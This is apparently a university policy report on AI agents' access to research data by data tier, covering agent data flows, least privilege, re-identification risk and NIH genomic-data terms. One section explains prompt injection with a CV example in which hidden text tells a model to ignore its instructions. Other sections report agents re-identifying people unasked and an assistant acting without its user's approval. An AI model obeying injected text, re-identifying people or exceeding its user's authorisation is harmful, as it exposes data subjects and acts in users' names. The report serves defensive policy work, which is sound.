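# University policy on giving AI agents access to research data, by data tier and level of human oversight

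## AI agents, research data and what delegation means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, reading files, running code or using websites. Researchers use agents to search documentation, write analysis code, clean datasets and draw figures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used agent products. A university policy on agents and research data specifies which data an agent may use, what it may do with that data, and how closely a person must watch it.

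Such a policy governs delegation, in which a person or office authorises an agent to use named data for a named task within stated limits, and remains responsible for the result. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* treats an agent's actions as those of whoever authorised it. Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, likewise holds users responsible for whatever they submit, publish, approve or run. A researcher who merely starts an agent in a folder of files has given it access but has not delegated in this sense, because the researcher has not specified the data, the task or the limits.

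### What an agent does that a chat assistant does not

In a chat, a person types a question and the model produces an answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, points out that this older kind of exchange used no outside data and took no action in the world. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as opening a file. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action, until the task is done. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the task, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, explains.

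Agents require the user to make decisions at a different point than early coding assistants did, which made a suggestion and waited for the user to accept or reject it. In working guidelines for law faculty at the University of Pennsylvania, Polk Wagner observes that agents often take a series of actions without the user approving each one, so the user has to decide beforehand which folder, permissions, and connections to mail or cloud storage to give the agent. He adds that most products ask before each action by default, but most also let the user relax this setting.

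A trial at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility in Germany, shows why people relax approval requirements. Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026), in *From Overload to Insights*, built an agent that retrieves documentation, writes analysis code and runs it on the facility's computing cluster, then tested it in 13 one-hour sessions with staff. In the early sessions the agent produced many approval requests, some for harmless read operations. The team concluded that requests should concentrate on code edits and code execution, where a mistake does damage. This is a sensible use of human attention, but it lets the agent read data without approval, and reading can be the step at which data leave the university.

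Whether data leave the university depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so data leave whenever the agent sends them to the model. A local model runs on machines the university controls. The distinction is easy to miss because an agent program can run on a researcher's own laptop and still call a hosted model for every decision. Scientists at European XFEL insisted that the system not send data to third parties, and Fuchs and colleagues looked for tools that support local models.

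### One task, step by step

Suppose a researcher has a file of 12,000 readings from cultured heart cells. She starts an agent that uses a hosted model and types, "Clean this file and plot beat rate against time." This sequence is typical.

The agent lists the folder and sends the file names to the model along with her request. The model then requests the first 20 rows to check the column format, and the agent reads them from disk and sends them to the provider. *AI-assisted coding*, a researcher's March 2026 post about using Anthropic's agent Claude Code near brain-imaging data, warns that the contents of any file the agent reads go to Anthropic's servers.

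The model then returns a script that converts dates, removes duplicates and marks gaps. The agent runs it on her laptop, so all 12,000 rows can be processed without leaving the machine. Only what the script prints goes back to the model. The first run stops at 35 more rows with malformed dates, so the agent prints them, sends them to the model and receives a corrected script. By now 55 of the 12,000 rows, less than 0.5 per cent, have gone to the provider. This may matter little for cell readings, but in a file about people, the rows that break a script are often the unusual records, which are the easiest to recognise.

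Next the agent writes a cleaned file and an image of the plot. If the script saves the cleaned file under the original file name, it overwrites the raw readings, and she can recover them only from a backup. The script also contains scientific choices, such as which duplicate to keep, that she can't see in the plot.

The last step is logging, which users seldom see. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code stores session transcripts as plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default. Anthropic keeps its own copy for 30 days under standard commercial terms, and for five years for personal accounts whose owners allow training on the data. The 55 rows therefore exist in the original file, in a transcript on the laptop and on the provider's servers. Wharton tells its users that such records are as sensitive as the data that passed through them.

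A local model would remove the transfer to the provider. The reading, the overwriting and the transcript on the laptop would remain.

### Inherited permissions, least privilege and prompt injection

An agent usually runs under its user's account and inherits that account's permissions. Suppose a doctoral student asks an agent to tidy one spreadsheet and starts it in a home directory that also links to the group's shared drive. When the agent looks for a file that explains the column names, it can open the patient records on that drive because the student can. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* guide warns of the same risk with shared folders, mailing lists and research systems.

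Fuchs and colleagues note that their agent has the same permissions as the person who set it up, so it can do nothing that the person could not do, and they regard deliberate abuse as a minor threat. Those permissions do limit what the agent can do, but it is likely to use more of its access than a person would. A person with access to 10,000 files opens a handful in a day, while an agent can search them all in one session. A person also does not send a copy of a file to a company by reading it. The XFEL team itself leaves open the problem of users who unintentionally cause harm through an agent acting on its own, and suggests confining the agent to specific directories.

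That remedy applies an older rule, least privilege, which gives an account only the access its task needs. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits agents as written. In the student's case, it would mean copying the one spreadsheet into an empty folder, letting the agent read and write only there, and withdrawing the access afterwards. The University of Birmingham explains the idea with the example of an uninformed intern, to whom nobody would give a connection that can delete a database.

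Prompt injection is text hidden in a document, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In research, the manual for a downloaded dataset could contain an instruction, hidden in white type, to upload the neighbouring folder to an outside address.

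The weakness arises because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, without the built-in boundary that a database can keep between them. David C therefore doubts that anyone will fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use every tool the agent has. The damage from an injected instruction then depends on the agent's access. The student's agent could give away patient records if it can access the whole shared drive, but only a single spreadsheet if it is limited to a folder containing just that file.

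### Six action classes and three harms

University guidance describes many things that agents do with data, from bulk edits to changes in sharing settings. The table groups them into six classes, which are a working synthesis of that guidance and not a published standard.

| Action class | What the agent does | Instance in the cleaning task | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens a file, lists a folder, queries a database | Looks at the first 20 rows | Disclosure, if the model is hosted |
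| Compute | Runs code over the data | Converts dates, removes duplicates | Wrong results that look right |
| Write | Creates or changes a file or record | Saves the cleaned readings | Corruption or loss |
| Export | Sends data or results elsewhere, or opens them to others | Emails the plot to a co-author | Disclosure, and an act in the researcher's name |
| Delete | Removes files or records | Clears files it takes to be temporary | Loss |
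| Pass on | Hands the task to another agent | Starts a second agent to check the plot | Any harm within the second agent's reach |

When an agent uses a hosted model, it also sends the data it reads to the model's provider. Permission to read is therefore incomplete unless the policy names the model that will receive the data.

The harms in the last column fall into three types. One is disclosure, which means that information reaches someone who should not have it. Stanford lists several ways this can happen, such as an outside company keeping logs or an agent retrieving a whole folder when it needs only one file.

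Corruption or loss covers deleted and overwritten files, as well as damage that is harder to notice. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) cautions that an AI system may segment, summarise or combine data in ways the researcher cannot see. A cleaning step that drops every incomplete record can change a result without producing an error message.

The remaining harm is an action the agent takes in the researcher's name, such as messaging a collaborator, changing who can open a folder, or submitting a form that commits the laboratory to something. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report of a case outside research, in which an AI assistant took another customer off a gym's waiting list to get its user a place. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

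These harms require different protections. Backups let a laboratory restore deleted files, but they don't help after data have been disclosed. Removing names from a dataset lowers the risk of disclosure, but an agent can still overwrite the data. Even with public data, where disclosure is not a concern, an agent can damage the laboratory's working copy or email a wrong figure to a journal.

### Why rules about pasting fall short

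Many researchers know AI rules as a list of what they may not paste into a chatbot. Such a rule works in a chat because a person selects each piece of text and can stop before sending it. An agent can send data without a person selecting it first. The researcher with the heart-cell readings followed the rule, since she typed one sentence and pasted no data, but 55 rows still went to the provider.

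A university could reply that its rule covers any data that reaches the tool, however it gets there. Wharton tells its staff that its data requirements apply to every file, command result, log and connected resource the assistant can see. This reading fixes the rule for disclosure, but it doesn't settle whether an agent may overwrite, delete or send anything. Users would also have to know in advance what the agent will open, yet the University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance notes that agents can link to new data sources and suddenly widen the range of data they touch.

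Research data widen the gap because they are often stored in ordinary files. A database can block a user from querying tables they don't have permission to read. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that spreadsheets and similar files usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

### The three questions a policy must answer

A policy has to state which delegations the university allows, who decides on them, and under what limits the agent works.

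Published advice already differs on where AI agents should be used. The six cyber security agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The University of Kansas, in its *AI Agents* advisory, accepts that agents may suit controlled research environments with proper safeguards. Neither explains how a laboratory with both public and patient data should handle each, so agent use has to be decided separately for each dataset and action.

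A login shows that a person may use the data, but not whether that person may share them with an outside company's model, which raises the question of who decides. Wharton expects researchers to confirm that ethics approvals, data use agreements and contracts permit a tool before it accesses research data.

Written instructions are a weak way to limit an agent. Fuchs and colleagues put their rules in a text file that the agent was meant to follow, but its behaviour still varied with the model and the wording. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that duties such as consent and purpose limits belong in the system's permissions, where software can enforce them, as well as in policy documents.

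Agents are probably already at work in universities that have not answered these questions. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines* say that agents are likely reaching the school's systems already and that there is no reliable way to detect them.

### The example laboratory

An invented laboratory that studies inherited heart disease supplies the worked cases. Its mixture of data is ordinary. The researcher behind *AI-assisted coding* tests one piece of software on three brain-imaging datasets, two of them open to anyone and one under an agreement that forbids sharing with third parties. The heart laboratory holds four:

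- **(a) A public dataset.** Gene-activity measurements from mouse hearts, which anyone can download from an open repository and reuse without conditions.
- **(b) Unpublished measurements.** The laboratory's own recordings of cultured heart cells, including the 12,000 readings in the cleaning example. They concern no identifiable person, and the group has a paper in preparation that depends on them.
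- **(c) De-identified patient records.** Records of 8,000 patients, one row each, with diagnoses, drugs and test results. A hospital removed the names and supplied the rest under a data use agreement, the contract under which a data holder lets named people use a dataset for a stated purpose. Removing names does not always make such data anonymous.
- **(d) Controlled-access genomes.** The genomes of 2,000 people, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which releases them only to approved users for an approved project.

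The postdoctoral researcher who runs most of the analyses has approval to use all four, and opens them from one university account.

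## Sorting research data into tiers

Because one account opens all four of the laboratory's datasets, data tiers, rather than account access, have to determine which data an agent may use. Universities commonly use three to five tiers to decide where staff should store a file and who may see it. Many now also use them to decide what staff may give to an AI tool, though the tiers suit single files better than agents.

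### How a dataset gets its tier

A dataset's tier depends on whether the data identify people, what the law and any contract require, and how much harm a leak or loss would cause.

Research data vary in how easily they identify a person. *Research data risk classification framework and guidelines* (Vanezi and Milligan, 2025), written for the University of Waterloo in Canada, distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name, from indirect ones, which identify a person only in combination. In coded data, a code replaces the name. Anonymised data have had their direct identifiers permanently removed, while anonymous data never contained any.

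Laws and contracts can put data in a higher tier regardless of what the data contain. Stanford University's *Risk Classifications* places data in the top class if the law requires their protection, or if Stanford would have to notify the government or the person concerned after improper access. Ohio State University's *Institutional Data* (2007, last revised 2021) lists contractual requirements among the reasons for assigning data to either of its two upper levels. Engine measurements with no personal information can therefore rank high if a sponsor's contract forbids disclosure.

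The University of Auckland's *Data classification standard* sorts research data partly by the type of ethics approval a study needed. Data from a low-risk study with expedited approval are Internal, and data from a study that needed full approval are Sensitive. Researchers already know which approval they received, so the rule is easy to apply. But it classifies whole studies rather than individual files, so even a harmless file from a fully reviewed trial, such as a log of room temperatures, would be Sensitive.

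Vanezi and Milligan rate harm on a scale from mild to serious, including harm from corrupted or unavailable data as well as from disclosure. They tell researchers to choose the higher category when in doubt.

An agent encounters many unlabelled files, so the default tier matters a great deal. Griffith University's *Research Data Classification Guide* (2024) makes Sensitive the default for all research data. Ohio State's default is Internal. Stanford tells its researchers that, apart from regulated data such as health records, research data mostly fall into its Low class. An unlabelled file of cell readings would therefore start in the equivalent of Tier 3 at Griffith, Tier 2 at Ohio State and Tier 1 at Stanford.

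### Four schemes on one scale

The table maps four published university schemes onto the four tiers used in this report. The mapping is provisional and based on the schemes' definitions, and none of the universities has endorsed it.

| Tier | Waterloo | Auckland | Ohio State | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Public | Low | Public | S1 Public | Low |
| 2 Internal | Medium | Internal | S2 Internal | Moderate, some Low |
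| 3 Confidential | High | Sensitive | S3 Private | High |
| 4 Restricted | Very High | Restricted, some Sensitive | S4 Restricted | High |

The highest tiers match least well. Vanezi and Milligan put health information with direct or indirect identifiers in Very High. Auckland reserves Restricted for data whose disclosure would severely harm the university and damage the national interest, so a file of named patients would normally be classed as Sensitive. Stanford has three classes, but its table of approved services has four columns because it splits High into protected health information and all other High data.

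Commercial value also affects which tier data falls into. Auckland treats data that may lead to a patent application as Sensitive. Ohio State University's *Data Element Classification Assignments* (2022) lists patents as Internal and trade secrets as Private. A heart laboratory with a promising drug target would get a stricter classification at Auckland than at Ohio State.

A single university can use two scales that don't match. The University of Waterloo classifies research data from Low to Very High, but its list of AI tools uses a scale written for administrative records, from Public to Highly Restricted. Its *Approval & Support* page acknowledges that the categories do not map one to one. Researchers who have classified a dataset correctly must still convert the result to the second scale before looking up a tool, and a mistake in that step can lead them to choose the wrong tool.

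### Tying tiers to AI tools

The simplest rules depend on whether the university has a contract with the AI provider. Palo Alto University's *AI Usage by Data Classification* sorts data into public, private and restricted classes. Tools without a university agreement may receive only public data. Approved tools may also receive private data, and restricted data if the user obtains approval and adds safeguards. The University of Montana's *UM AI Data Protection Standard*, issued in March 2026, likewise prohibits putting data from its two highest classes into tools outside university control, and it applies the normal handling rules to approved tools.

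This rule is short enough to remember, but its weakness is that "approved" covers both a chat window and an agent with access to a whole drive.

Tiered rules specify which AI products may be used with each class of data. Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* covers about thirty tools and three classes of data (public, private and restricted). Staff may use Claude Code with public data only, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with public and private data if they sign in with a university account. No coding tool on the list may be used with restricted data, although Microsoft's Copilot Chat may. The university does not approve OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, even for public data.

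The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) adds handling advice for each data level, a list of permitted and unauthorised uses, and separate guidance on agents and on coding with AI. The university's *Microsoft Copilot* page applies this advice to one product, advising staff to sign in with a university account for approved work with Internal or Confidential data.

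A list of approved products is clearer than a principle, but it dates quickly and doesn't apply at other universities. The University of Waterloo's *AI tools and guidance* approves Claude under a university licence for data up to its Restricted level, while SMU lists Claude for public data only. Waterloo's approval depends on its own contract and risk assessment, which a collaborator elsewhere may not have.

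SMU also warns that approving a platform does not approve every agent, plugin or connector that works with it, because these may send data to other companies. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Things to Consider When Using AI at Work* treats each add-in as a separate vendor that needs its own review. Suppose a researcher uses an approved assistant with Tier 2 data, then adds a connector to another company's reference manager. The data and the product name are unchanged, but a company that has no contract with the university now receives the text. A tool-by-tier table therefore has to specify the account, edition and connectors as well as the product.

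The same caution applies to local models. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* generally allow research with them, but ask local IT staff to confirm that the software has no agent or web-search features that reach beyond the machine. A local model that searches the web can put a patient's details into a search query. The University of Georgia's *UGA Guidance on Acceptable Use of AI* (2025) requires free or open-source tools to run entirely locally, with no cloud connection, before staff use them on sensitive data.

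### When harmless files are joined

Setting a tier for one file means assuming that the file will be read on its own. Suppose the laboratory keeps details of its 8,000 patients in three files with a shared row number. The first gives birth year, the second postal area (the first three digits of a US ZIP code), and the third diagnosis. Suppose also that the patients are evenly spread over 80 birth years and 20 areas, and 40 of them have a rare heart condition.

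Each file reveals little on its own. Each patient shares a birth year with 99 others and an area with 399 others, and even a patient with the rare condition is one of 40. A careful person could put each file in Tier 2. The table shows how identifiable one patient with the rare condition becomes as an agent joins the files.

| Fields joined | Calculation | Records that match her |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8,000 |
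| Birth year | 8,000 ÷ 80 | 100 |
| Birth year and area | 100 ÷ 20 | 5 |
| Birth year, area and diagnosis | Herself, plus 4 others with a 1 in 200 chance each | 1.02 on average |

About 39 of the 40 patients with the rare condition would each be the only match for their details. If half the group shared a patient's diagnosis, about three records would match, so people with rare diseases bear most of the risk of being identified.

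Naming the person in a unique row requires another source, such as a local news story about a 65-year-old fundraiser with the condition. If this hospital treats everyone in the region who has it, the match is reliable and links her name to her drugs and test results. If other hospitals also treat it, the row could be someone else's.

The usual rule for mixed data does not account for combinations that are more sensitive than their parts. Stanford applies the highest class among the parts, so three Tier 2 files are still Tier 2 when combined. Ohio State's policy comes closer because it allows a combination to have a different level from its elements. Its list rates a photograph of one physical key as S3 and a collection of such photographs as S4. Staff can look up combinations in the university's *Institutional Data Policy and Calculator*, but only if they know beforehand what they will combine.

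Northeast Ohio Medical University's *Data Classification* keeps certain public datasets in the lowest tier only if the research will not merge them in a way that might identify individuals. A person planning an analysis can promise this, but an agent chooses which datasets to join as it works, so its user can keep the promise only by limiting which files it can open. The classification should therefore cover the combined data the agent can reach in a session.

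### De-identified data and an agent that can search

The University of Auckland's *Applying the Data Classification Standard to research* allows researchers to lower the classification of data by anonymising or aggregating it. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, goes further and lifts its restrictions once records meet its de-identification standard.

Guidance from HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to meet that standard. Under Safe Harbor, the data holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of a way to identify anyone from what remains. The data holder may keep the birth year of people under 90, and the first three ZIP digits if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The three files above could meet these conditions. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person documents that the risk of identifying someone is very small. HHS accepts that some risk remains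 under both methods.

That risk depends heavily on how detailed the data are. HealthBlawg's *OCR releases HIPAA Privacy Rule guidance on de-identifying PHI* (2012) reproduces an HHS table with two estimates, neither of which includes a diagnosis. Birth year, gender and three ZIP digits single out about 0.04 per cent of US residents. A full birth date, gender and five ZIP digits single out more than half.

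The effort needed to identify people in such records used to protect them, and agents reduce that effort. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents 1,000 anonymous film-rating histories and a noisy fragment of one of them, with no web access. When the fragment had two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right history 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 and 56 to 60 per cent for an older hand-built method. With eight ratings, the older method exceeded 98 per cent, so the agents' main advantage there was that they needed only plain-language instructions.

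Another of their tests matters more for ordinary research. It used a purpose-built benchmark in which every case contained a true match. Claude 4.5 linked records to the correct person in 16 of 20 cases, although the task did not ask it to. Instructing the agent to respect privacy suppressed the linking but made it perform somewhat worse on the task.

Published text appears especially vulnerable to re-identification. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous online profiles. When set so that 90 per cent of its proposed matches were correct, their method found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none at the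 same accuracy.

These studies used film ratings and interviews, not hospital tables. A row of drug codes and test values contains fewer details that can be searched for online than an interview does, although a rare diagnosis can help identify someone. The studies justify caution about de-identified patient records, but they do not show how often an agent would identify a patient.

De-identifying data should still move it to a lower tier, because it removes the easiest way to identify someone and because researchers need a reason to do it. How far the tier drops depends on what else the agent can access. Under the HHS expert test, the expert judges the risk of re-identification by an "anticipated recipient" who may have other "reasonably available information". An expert who assumed that the recipient would be a human statistician did not assess the risk from an agent that can search the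 web and open every file on the group's drive. Waterloo allows de-identified samples in unapproved AI tools only if the official responsible for the data confirms that the risk of re-identification is negligible.

One workable rule is to lower the data's tier by one step only if the agent can access neither the open web nor other records about individuals. No university in this comparison has published the rule in this form.

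### Logs, memory and other by-products

An agent also creates data that nobody has classified. If it works on patient records, its session transcript will contain rows from those records, just as the earlier transcript contained heart-cell readings.

An agent's memory can carry data from one tier to another. Suppose an agent works on the patient records on Monday and notes that row 4,417 is the only patient born in 1961 with the rare condition. On Tuesday it loads Monday's notes while plotting public mouse data with web search switched on. The researcher believes she is running a Tier 1 session, but it now contains Tier 3 data. Ko and colleagues cite earlier research in which persistent memory exposed sensitive content again in later conversations. Their agents also traced redacted chat logs to individuals, so deleting the names from a transcript may not make it safe to share.

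Trained models need a tier too. The University of Saskatchewan's *Data Handling Guidelines for AI* warn that a model can leak its training data and advise staff to treat access to the model as access to the raw data. NIH likewise treats generative models trained on its controlled-access genomes as derived data. If the heart laboratory trained a small model on its patient records and posted the model in a public repository, it would be exporting Tier 3 data.

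A university could give every by-product the highest tier of anything the agent could open in that session, until a person inspects it and lowers the tier. This proposal builds on Saskatchewan's reasoning and Stanford's rule for mixed data. It will sometimes rate a file too high. If the agent had access to Tier 3 data, even a transcript that lists only file names would have to follow Tier 3 storage rules until someone inspected it and lowered its tier. Summary results are the usual candidates for a lower tier. Waterloo, for instance, lists aggregate data as Medium. A count of patients by area and rare diagnosis is an exception, since a cell containing one person describes that person.

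### Public data that nobody can replace

If a university sorted data by confidentiality alone, a century of river readings that anyone can download for free would fall in the lowest tier and get the weakest protection. But an agent with write access to the master copy could overwrite a reading that no one can take again.

Some universities use a single scale to rank both confidentiality and importance. Harvard University's *Risk Classification* places a system in Level 4 of 5 if it stores only public data but must stay available for critical work. The University of Otago's *Information Security Classifications Guidelines* (2026) puts strategically significant study databases, such as that of the Dunedin Study, in its Restricted tier. Both approaches protect valuable data, but combining the two concerns in one scale also limits read access. For example, a rule barring agents from Level 4 would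 stop an agent from reading public river data stored on such a system.

Universities can avoid this problem by rating confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as Ohio University's *Data Classification* does. The University of Georgia classifies data either by need for protection or by need for availability. For agents, one extra label for irreplaceable datasets solves most of the problem. The agent works on a copy of any dataset with that label and cannot write to or delete the original, whatever its tier.

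### The laboratory's four datasets

The table gives each of the heart laboratory's datasets a tier and records whether the laboratory could replace it.

| Dataset | Tier | Replaceable? | What decides the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Public mouse data | 1 | Yes, by another download | Anyone may use it without conditions |
| (b) Unpublished heart-cell recordings | 2 | No | No identifiable person, but a paper depends on them |
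| (c) De-identified patient records | 3 | Yes, from the hospital | Health data under an agreement, with indirect identifiers |
| (d) Controlled-access genomes | 4 | Yes, with NIH approval | Detailed personal data, released for one approved project |

Griffith's default would move dataset (b) to Tier 3, as would Auckland's rule if the group planned a patent. Stanford would let the data's owner choose between Low and Moderate.

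Dataset (c) is the hardest to place, because published schemes support both a low and a high classification. Saskatchewan classifies de-identified personal information as Internal, but data under third-party agreements that restrict access as Restricted. Waterloo's Low class includes information stripped of direct identifiers, while its Very High class includes health information with indirect identifiers. A table of birth years, areas and diagnoses fits both descriptions. Placing the dataset in Tier 3 assumes that the same records with names would be in Tier 4 and that de-identification lowers them by one tier. If the agent has open web search, the dataset should be treated as Tier 4.

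For the genomes, Stanford's risk class and the data holder's terms can lead to different storage rules. Stanford approves its Oak storage system for NIH controlled-access data, but not for High Risk data in general. A laboratory therefore has to check the NIH terms even after it has assigned the data to a tier.

Auckland often asks researchers to base decisions about a whole project on the highest data classification in it. By the same logic, every agent session under the postdoctoral researcher's ordinary account is Tier 4, even one that only plots mouse data. A session under an account that can open only the mouse data is Tier 1.

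## Laws, funder rules and data agreements that limit delegation

A dataset's tier indicates how carefully the laboratory should handle it, but not whether the university has the right to let an agent use it. A hospital and the NIH set terms for the patient records and the genomes before the data arrived, and the law and the participants' consent add further limits. The university can set stricter limits, but it can't waive any of these.

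### NIH's terms for controlled-access genomes

To get controlled-access genomes from NIH, researchers submit a data access request that describes the project and names the people who will work on it. If NIH approves, the principal investigator and the university are both bound by a contract called the NIH Data Use Certification. Its non-transferability term bars them from passing the data, or anything derived from the data, to any person or organisation not identified in the request, unless NIH agrees in writing.

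NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081, March 2025) applies this term to AI. Researchers breach it if they enter controlled-access data into public generative AI tools, through a prompt or any other interface. The notice does not mention agents, but an agent that opens a genome file and sends part of it to a public hosted model also enters that data into the model's prompt.

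The notice also classes generative models trained on the data, and their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as derived data. Approved users may share such a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. The wording on training is unclear, since one passage lists training among the acts that breach the term and a later one allows it if NIH has approved the use. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) resolves this in its *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*, which tells researchers that they need NIH's approval to train models.

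Other terms of the certification were not written with AI in mind, but an agent could easily breach them.

| Term | What it requires | How an agent could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Research use | Use only for the project in the approved request | An open-ended instruction leads it to study a disease outside the project |
| Non-identification | No attempt to identify participants, directly or indirectly | It searches the web to explain a rare variant and finds the family that carries it |
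| Incident reporting | Notice to NIH within 24 hours of identifying the incident, then a detailed report within 3 business days | It sends rows to an outside model, and the laboratory has no log to show which rows |
| Destruction | Deletion of all copies and derived data at the end, apart from a minimum for record-keeping | Copies survive in transcripts, memory files and the provider's storage |

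The non-identification term is at particular risk of being breached because an agent may identify people without being told to, as Ko and colleagues found. The requirement to destroy data conflicts with how some providers store it. NIH grants access for one year at a time, but Anthropic has a five-year retention period for some personal accounts, so a copy could outlast a one-year project by four years.

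A breach in one laboratory can also halt the work of groups that have never used an agent. If a university stops complying, NIH may suspend its access to every controlled-access dataset under the genomic policy.

Under the security rules, agreements signed or renewed since 25 January 2025 require systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information. The University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management* explains that the standard covers any system that processes or transmits the data, including workstations. It therefore covers a laptop running an agent on genomic data, even if the model runs locally. UCSF also requires derived datasets, including summary results, to stay in its compliant systems, so an agent there would not be allowed to save a table of results to an ordinary shared folder.

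### What NIH has not yet settled

In the March 2025 notice, NIH promised guidance on the responsible use and sharing of generative models. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the limits on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause, imposed because models can memorise and leak their training data. NIH took comments until 16 July 2025 but does not appear to have issued the guidance by early October 2026, so the pause still applies.

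A laboratory could comply with two 2026 documents that are easy to mistake for that guidance and still breach the non-transferability term. In May, NIH (2026) published research integrity reminders about invented references, altered images and AI-written grant applications. In August, the Office of Research Integrity, part of the US health department, issued guidance on generative AI and research misconduct. According to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, the August guidance requires researchers to identify the AI tools they used and explain how they used them.

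NIH's Controlled-Access Data Policy also still appears to be a draft. NIH (2025) published it in December as notice NOT-OD-26-023, closed the comment period on 18 March 2026, and released the responses in April as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). The draft would require NIH-funded institutions to protect eleven types of human data, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the head, even if they do not share the data.

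The draft's requirements do not cover AI tools, so adopting it would not settle whether an agent may use the data, but it would bring more datasets under access controls. A laboratory that recorded human heart cells with NIH funding would also have to assess whether data outside the eleven types needed protection. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. That would help groups that train models there, but it would not permit an agent to send data to a hosted model outside those environments.

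### Is the agent a tool or its provider a recipient?

Most requests depend on whether the agent counts as a tool of the approved user, like a statistics package, or whether the company that runs its model counts as a new recipient of the data. NIH's terms do not answer this directly. It helps to consider the program and the company separately.

The program fits within existing rules. NIST SP 800-171 allows access by processes that act for authorised users, according to the *Nist 800-171 R2 task list*, a set of working notes on the standard. This wording and NIST's definition of least privilege both cover an agent that runs under an approved user's account. The agent cannot be an approved user itself, because NIH gives that status to people who agree to its terms, such as the principal investigator and the staff and trainees they supervise.

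The company that hosts the model is harder to classify. One reason to treat it as part of the tool is that NIH already lets approved users rent outside computers. Where the access process asks for a Cloud Use Statement, the applicant names the company, its security standard and the work it will do. The certification's definition of a cloud provider includes companies that offer software as a service, which many hosted models are.

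NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) uses similar reasoning. It requires outside partners without direct federal funding to get their own approval before using the data, but exempts cloud providers and third-party IT systems. These terms govern people who build or maintain data systems, so they support the argument only by analogy.

A closer precedent is the imputation server, an online service that estimates genetic variants a study did not measure. NIH explains in its draft policy that approved users may upload controlled-access data to such servers in limited circumstances. One such server, run for the TOPMed programme, encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days. NIH considers this arrangement consistent with non-transferability. An outside service can therefore receive genomes without counting as a prohibited recipient. However, NIH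 allowed this for particular servers and has not extended it to language models.

The case against begins with the March 2025 notice, which specifically concerns generative AI and gives "third party tools" as its example of public ones. A model under a university contract is not public in the ordinary sense, but a third party runs it, and NIH has not explained which fact matters. NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* also requires researchers to ensure that only approved users can access the data files. NIH's policy page on AI warns that data sent to an outside AI provider could be disclosed unintentionally.

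Processing the data can't by itself make the model's provider a recipient, because an ordinary cloud computer also has to read the data to process them. The case for treating the provider as a recipient is stronger if it stores prompts for its own purposes or trains on them, because it then gains something from the data that the owner of a rented computer normally would not.

The university can negotiate contract terms that prevent such reuse, and deleting the data after each session would make the service more like the imputation server. But NIH, which holds the data, would still have to consent to the company having them.

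### Three ways to run the model

The table tests both readings against NIH's terms. It is a reasoned application of those terms, not a ruling by NIH.

| Where the model runs | If the provider counts as a tool | If the provider counts as a recipient | Safe course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a university contract | Allowed if NIH accepts the named service and it meets the security standard | Barred until NIH approves the provider | Get NIH's written answer first |
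| Hosted, without a university contract | Barred, because the university can't vouch for security or deletion | Barred | Do not use it |
| Local | Allowed on a compliant system for the approved project | No outside provider receives the data | Use it, within NIH's other terms |

The readings differ only for a hosted model under a university contract. A contract that forbids training on the data and requires deletion after 30 days protects the data better than a personal account would, but NIH is not a party to it. The principal investigator also has to vouch for the provider's security. Under the *NIST Attestation Language* (2026) of the ABCD Study, a large US study of adolescent brain development, the investigator ticks a box attesting that any cloud provider or third-party system used for analysis meets NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent standard.

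Compliance depends on how each university has set up and assessed its cloud environment, so using a familiar provider does not guarantee it. UCSF offers a compliant environment on Amazon's cloud, but Washington University in St. Louis's (WashU's) *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* rules out NIH controlled-access data in the university's Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Box environments. A WashU researcher therefore could not use a model hosted through the university's Microsoft account to work with this data.

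Without a university contract, it makes no difference whether the AI service counts as a tool or a recipient. A postdoctoral researcher who pays for her own subscription cannot require the company to meet NIH's security standard, and the data access request does not name the company.

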